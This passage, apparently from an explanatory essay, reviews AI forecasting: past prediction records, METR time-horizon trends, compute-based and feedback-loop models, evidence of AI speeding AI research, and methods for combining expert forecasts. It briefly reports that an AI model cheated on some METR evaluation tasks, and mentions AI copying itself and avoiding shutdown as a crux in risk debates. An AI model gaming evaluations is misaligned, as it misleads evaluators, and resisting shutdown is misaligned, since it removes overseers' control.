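Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and knew about the earlier misses, and some did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, who had answered a survey about the coming year. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual score of 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88%, against 80.9%).

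The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from a wider group, including himself, and found more serious underestimates. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the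 spring 2026 LEAP survey expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos preview came close to that before the survey closed.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert was more optimistic in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formally validating the solution could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had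 given a Millennium solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with genuinely new ideas.

Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

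### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people have expected too much of AI for as long as the field has existed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Driverless taxis did reach the public, but much more slowly than Musk predicted.

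AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had bet that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, and it did. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, especially since the site picks the most prominent ones.

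In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Hinton drew a conclusion about jobs from a prediction about capability. The conclusion wouldn't have followed even if the prediction had been right, because a hospital can use AI to read scans and still need more radiologists.

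Forecasts of fast progress have also been closer to the truth recently than they were in Simon's day. Todd found that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and 18 months. Even the scenario *AI 2027* has been only moderately too fast, with measurable progress at about 75% of the predicted pace, according to a July 2026 update in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, for example, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

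### How much to correct the next forecast

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, it seems natural to move their next forecasts earlier, since a forecaster who can tell which way she will revise her probabilities next year should revise them now. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier, and they think this agreement between methods strengthens the evidence. It does so only somewhat, because the methods aren't fully independent: the people behind all of them have watched the same AI systems improve.

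It is reasonable to correct a forecast for past errors, but the correction should usually be smaller than the past error. Suppose a forecaster finds that the milestones she predicted in 2025 arrived in half the time she expected. Her median for another milestone is now late 2036, ten years away. Applying the full correction would move it to late 2031. That would assume she will keep making the same error, but her 2025 forecasts were all about one burst of progress and might have failed together for reasons that won't recur.

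She can decide how much of the error to correct by comparing how much forecasters differ in their lasting bias toward being too slow or too fast with how much a single forecaster's errors vary from one period to the next. If the two are about equal, and forecasters have no bias on average, one period of evidence justifies half the correction. Because her error was a ratio, half the correction means dividing ten years by the square root of two instead of by two. Her new median is about seven years away, in late 2033. Three separate periods with similar errors would justify three-quarters of the correction, which would put the median about six years away.

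She should correct less if her forecast already accounts for the recent acceleration. Todd's later forecasts did, so shifting them toward even faster progress because his earlier ones were too slow would count the same evidence twice.

The superforecasters were too sure when they gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, so another possible remedy is to widen the forecast as well as shift it. Overconfident forecasters can be wrong in either direction, as these were about hydrogen prices. Widening a timeline puts more probability on very early and very late dates, which fits a record that includes both Simon's forecast and the recent surprises in mathematics.

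The correction shouldn't carry over automatically to other kinds of questions. The recent underestimates were mostly about capabilities and revenue. They are a good reason to expect AI to beat the next benchmark sooner than forecasters predict, but a much weaker reason to change a forecast about employment, where expecting little change has worked so far. They are also weaker evidence about AGI than they might seem, because people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what will follow. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well.

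## Extrapolating trends and building models

In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The AI trend that forecasters most often extend is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, times the successful attempts, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to predict the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 80%.

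### From three hours to a working month

The Mythos preview's 80% horizon in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours. To reach tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon would have to double log₂(167/3.1) = 5.75 times, so the wait is 5.75 times the doubling time.

METR originally put the doubling time at about seven months, using models released since 2019. At that rate, the wait is 40 months, ending in September 2029. But horizons have grown faster since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at four months (Kokotajlo's estimate) or four and a half (Lifland's). With a four-month doubling time, the wait is 23 months, ending in April 2028.

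An error in the starting value changes the forecast less. If the true figure in May was half of what METR measured, the forecast date is later by one doubling, or four to seven months. Changing the target from a working month to a working year has a larger effect, adding 3.6 doublings, which is 14 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one.

The starting value is now seven months old, and METR's later figures can't replace it. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. (These are probably horizons at 50% success,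 which are several times longer than those at 80%.) METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. The gap between the lowest and highest is 4.6 doublings, or one and a half to nearly three years of progress. A forecaster can still extend the trend to the present, which gives an 80% horizon of between 6 and 10 hours in December 2026.

Over ten years, the same arithmetic gives horizons so long that nobody could time a person on the tasks. By May 2036, the horizon would be about 220 working years if it doubled every seven months, and more than a million working years if it doubled every four. The trend is useful for dates up to about 2030, but for the rest of the 2030s it implies little more than that something will have changed.

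### Why the trend may bend

Money is one limit on how long training runs can keep growing. Suppose the most expensive run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. After four years it would cost $81 billion, which a few companies could pay. After ten it would cost $59 trillion, about half of what the world produces in a year. Chips and electricity can run short before money does, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Data could run short too, since companies have already trained on much of the good text on the internet, although AI can also learn by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

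In its introduction to a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR says the current rate of progress already requires "a potentially unsustainable pace of investment". In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises the same worry about Mythos, whose unusually good results may have come from an unusually large increase in computing power. Limits on investment and computing power will probably matter more for 2036 than for 2028, because many of the data centres that will be running in 2028 are already under construction.

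The trend could also bend upwards if AI speeds up AI research. Even a modest bend matters. The table gives the number of months it would take to go from 3.1 hours to 167 hours if each doubling takes 10% more or less time than the one before.

| | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 29 | 51 |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 23 | 40 |
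| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 18 | 32 |

In the bottom row, the horizon exceeds every finite length within 40 or 70 months. A real horizon can't become infinite, but a forecaster who trusts this curve will expect AI to do any task of this kind by about then, however long the task takes people.

It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. METR found that an exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date). It also rejects S-shaped curves, because growth has not yet slowed and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, comparing how well different curves predicted results it had held back. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which it attributes to reasoning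 models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models were a single change of method, so this acceleration is only weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

### What the tasks leave out of real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. AI agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might finish it much sooner.

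A horizon also doesn't show how uneven an AI's abilities are. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. An employer who gave it two-hour jobs would find it reliable for some kinds of work and useless for others.

These gaps may only delay the date. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of its horizon for software, it is ten doublings behind, or 40 to 70 months at the rates above. But forecasters have no trend to extend for work that nobody can define well enough to time, such as deciding which of a firm's problems is worth solving.

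Leading benchmarks also often become too easy within two years of their release, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so almost any five-year extrapolation has to join several together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining many benchmarks on one scale, so that harder tests can replace those that have become too easy.

### Biological anchors

Some forecasters extrapolate the inputs to AI, such as computation, instead of its performance. The best-known example is a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody would be able to pay for that much computation.

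No such AI existed, so Cotra based her estimates of the computation on biology. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to one's early thirties. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in those 10⁹ seconds. Her highest anchor was all the computation animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Between them were one anchor based on the size of the human genome and three based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Those three differed in how long the network would have to act before receiving feedback on its performance.

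Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution over the computation required. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how much companies would spend. Her median date was about 2050.

Later data changed the projections more than it changed the anchors. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 180-fold in five years, compared with fourfold if it halves every two and a half years. Spending also grew faster than Cotra had expected, and by 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040.

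The anchors are harder to test. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022 without producing transformative AI, but Cotra had thought this likely and gave that anchor little weight. The remaining anchors span many orders of magnitude, and how to weight them is a matter of judgement. Her method also left out AI's own contribution to research, which is the most important factor in the models that forecasters now use.

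### The AI Futures Model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's AI Futures Model starts from effective compute, a measure of progress that combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. METR defines the difference in effective compute between two AI models as how many times more computation the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. If a new model uses twice the computation and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

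The model is a feedback loop. Researchers develop better algorithms by running experiments on chips. Effective compute is the efficiency of those algorithms multiplied by the computation used for training. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and does more of the research, which speeds up further improvements to the algorithms.

The loop speeds up or dies away depending on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets AI and people do research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research, it takes three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If it needs two and a half times as much, it takes a quarter longer, and progress slows unless companies add chips or people.

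The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which could do the software engineers' work but might still choose the wrong experiments and waste a company's chips on them. The model therefore has a separate variable for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When AI is good enough at both coding and research taste, it reaches the second milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. Since an update in August 2026, algorithmic improvements in the model take effect only once a company has trained a new AI system with them, which makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

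The modellers also have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. At first they estimated this from the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder must have. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut that horizon from three years of work to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

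In August Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the requirement. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the gain (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially, so a forecaster needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months, or May 2028.

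The required uplift is still a guess, but it matters less than the required horizon did. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

The other new anchor is AI companies' revenue, which is much easier to measure but depends on more than AI ability. Todd points out that Anthropic drove the recent acceleration in revenue and that its growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which mildly encouraged the modellers. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs for each anchor without knowing the others' results.

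### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

If the feedback loop is operating, AI progress should speed up as AI takes over more of the research. In the autumn of 2026, METR looked for this speedup inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

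Other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also consists of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is therefore unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

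The claim that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration is harder to check than the 1.9, which outsiders can dispute using a published graph. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders mostly have to trust METR about the 80%.

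Doubling the pace of progress is a much bigger achievement than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in two steps. Researchers improve algorithms, but effective compute also grows because companies add chips. Suppose chips normally provide 40% of the growth and keep growing at the old rate. For total growth to double, algorithms have to improve *k* times as fast, where

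0.4 + 0.6*k* = 2,

so *k* is about 2.7. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers must be working about 2.7², or seven, times as fast.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She thinks the uplift may now need to be about ten times, because faster research also uses up easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of 12 times.

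In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers had become much faster would want to give them more chips. In the example above, increasing both labour and chips for experiments by a factor of 2.7 would be enough. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use computing power too. This matters for forecasts because Anthropic would have to keep buying chips at an increasing rate to sustain the part of the acceleration that comes from them.

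### The test of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. The figure can be roughly checked by hand. Progress was 0.9 above its old rate of 1, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which added to 1 gives 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from the model, and even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

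Forecasters outside the group had not expected it either. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, eight experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast as before for any two-year period before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%.

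The modellers responded by filtering. The model runs many times, each time drawing its parameters at random from the ranges that a forecaster thinks plausible, so that each run is one possible history. They kept the parameter ranges but threw out every run that didn't have a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would have reached that level. Among the runs they kept, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well made the date later, because it meant that the speed-up had grown more gradually than in most of those runs. They also tried several simpler methods:

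| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs filtered to match November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

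Filtering removes runs that contradict the present and keeps the forecast consistent, because the parameters that produce a large speed-up in 2026 also affect a run's later years. This is better than adjusting one parameter by hand until the model fits.

But filtering can only select from the runs the model can produce. If Anthropic's acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the runs that match it will do so for the wrong reason, and their forecasts for later years will be misleading. Filtering on 1.7 also treats that figure as known, although METR wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration from all causes were only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

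A surprise this large should also lower a forecaster's confidence in the model itself. Suppose she had given the model a 90% chance of being roughly right, and a 10% chance to a rival theory in which companies sometimes make one-off jumps. The speed-up METR saw had a 4% chance under the model and a 40% chance under the rival. The rival is now slightly more likely, because its weight is 0.1 × 40% = 4%, compared with 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% for the model. If the filtered model implies a 90% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 and the rival implies 30%, her forecast should be about 58%, rather than the 90% she would give if she filtered the runs without doubting the model.

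### Thin data, self-reports and free parameters

One plausible rival theory is that Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress on Epoch AI's index had already doubled in speed once, in 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

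The published scores are too few to rule this out. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that progress continued at the same rate after it as before. The internal models in METR's report make that argument hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

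If the cause was a one-off improvement in training, progress should continue at the new, faster rate, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising. Seth Lifland (2026) noticed, in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, that in December Anthropic mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above its best public model. Another commenter worked out that this was in line with the recent pace. So the faster progress has continued, but one on-trend score can't show whether the rate is still rising.

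Pretraining loss could help separate the explanations. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so an acceleration that came from reinforcement learning alone should have little effect on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish their loss curves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, though loss misses much of what makes recent models useful, since it is measured before reinforcement learning.

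Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI were doubling Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should see a similar speed-up, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) in November as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is evidence against a large speed-up, but it is not decisive, since AI might help researchers choose better experiments without running more.

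The evidence for uplift is even weaker, because most of it comes from asking people how much AI helps them. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions. In METR's own survey (2026), the median estimates were that AI made people three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

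An experiment would be a better way to measure the uplift from AI, but METR (2026) has found it increasingly hard to run one. When it tried to compare developers working with and without AI, more and more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. The measured uplift was between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because those who refused were probably the developers AI helped most.

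If we put these figures into the uplift formula and keep Kokotajlo's other numbers, a present uplift of 1.2 gives an Automated Coder in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration needn't distort the estimated growth rate. If employees always report three times the true gain, the doubling time is still right. This works as long as employees exaggerate by a constant factor, but that factor might well grow as they get more excited about AI.

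Finally, critics object that nobody has measured many of the model's parameters, including the required horizon, the value of research taste and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With enough unmeasured parameters, a modeller can fit almost any past data and still produce very different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential models of AI progress as they would those of a climate model. The modellers do publish their parameters and let readers change them, so critics can see which ones produce an early date.

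These choices affect forecasts most in the years that long-range planners care about. In August, three modellers using the same model and data gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, assuming that companies go as fast as they can. The dates by which they were 90% sure it would arrive were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070.

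## Asking experts and forecasters, and combining their answers

Three people can run the same model on the same data and get dates decades apart, because much of the forecast depends on their judgement. One response is to ask many more people for theirs. That raises the problems of whom to ask and how to combine their answers into a single number.

### Whom to ask

AI researchers know which methods are working, and those at the leading companies have often used systems that the public hasn't seen. But survey organisers choose them for their research rather than their forecasting skill. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues recruited the people policymakers were most likely to consult: highly cited scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential policy researchers. The panel began with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

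Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The rest earned it by doing very well on a public forecasting website run by the company Good Judgment. Superforecasters have a lot of practice with base rates and small probabilities, but in the XPT they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

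The two groups have since moved closer together. In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts, and they are now sometimes more worried. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. Among experts, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. All of them expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who know the most about unreleased systems but also have a reason to impress investors.

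Prediction markets pay people for being right, but this works less well for distant events because traders have to tie up their money. If they can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in 14 years is worth only about 50 cents today, so its price can't be read as a probability. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, either. Markets do better on questions that will be settled soon, though they don't always beat other methods. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The gap would be wider if she lost. This is weak evidence,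 since the same national mood affected all the races and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

### What the LEAP panel expected in spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional figures by 80% gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

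The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much experts disagree with one another. In the earlier surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that this uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts. If the same is true of AGI, and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a range reflecting both would be about √2 times as wide, or 37 years.

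The survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists used statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8 (of the century) and agriculture is a 9 (of the millennium). Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

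While the survey was still open, METR's result for the Mythos preview nearly exceeded the panel's end-of-year forecast for time horizons. The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks also looks slow. The median expert expected AI to complete them with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. But the best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, only 2.4 doublings short of eight. At four to seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in 2027, even without the Mythos result. The experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not extrapolated the trend.

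### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, on scenarios much like LEAP's. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run.

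Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. That would still make a large difference, because over twenty years an economy doubles at 3.5% but grows by 64% at 2.5%. However, the United States also grew at close to 3.5% a year after the Second World War, and some economic models in which AI automates both production and research predict growth several times faster.

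The economists argue that new technologies take decades to spread, and that regulation, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure will slow AI too. Respondents knew that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. The counterargument is that no past technology could do most jobs better than people, so the history of electricity or computers may be a poor guide. The economists seemed to recognise this, since their forecasts for the rapid scenario were much more spread out than their ordinary ones.

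Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less was about how soon it would arrive. A ministry that wants to know about growth in 2045 therefore can't find out by asking AI researchers for a better timeline.

### Three ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of some AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.6%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

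(1/99 × 2/98 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 50/50)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0655, and 0.0655/1.0655 ≈ 6.1%.

The three methods respond very differently to extreme answers:

| Method | Original forecasts | If the 50% were 90% | If the 1% were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 13.6% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 9.2% | 2.5% |

The median is a sensible choice when some people may have misread the question, typed the wrong number or exaggerated to make a point. LEAP uses it for most questions. But using it also means ignoring extreme answers from people who know something the others don't. And when a question splits 100% among several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. If three people give slow, moderate and rapid progress 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60, the medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which total only 70%. Murphy and colleagues switch to the mean for questions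 like this.

The mean is right if one of the five forecasters has the correct view and each is equally likely to be that person. It also suits someone estimating expected damage, because it accounts for the possibility that the most worried forecaster is right. But it gives that forecaster a lot of influence. If one of the five says 50%, the mean is at least 10%, whatever the others say.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same forecast whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their answers. Suppose all five learn something that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Each should multiply her odds by ten, and the combined forecast rises to about 40% either way. With the ordinary mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 41% and combining first gives 61%. The geometric mean makes most sense when everyone has thought carefully about small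 probabilities, so that the difference between 1% and 0.01% is meaningful. It is a bad choice for a quick public survey, because a single answer of zero makes the combined forecast zero.

None of these methods accounts for how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 20%. All three methods give 20%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds of 1/9 by 2.25 twice and arrive at 36%. Some forecasters therefore move the combined estimate further from the starting point. For AI timelines this adjustment should probably be small, because forecasters share most of their evidence.

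### Eight weeks of argument

Combining forecasts is hardest when people fall into two camps. Experts and superforecasters ended the XPT far apart on the risk of AI causing human extinction, and some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent long enough on the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

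The participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

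Hardly anyone was persuaded. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate.

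Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it could, and the concerned group less worried if it couldn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

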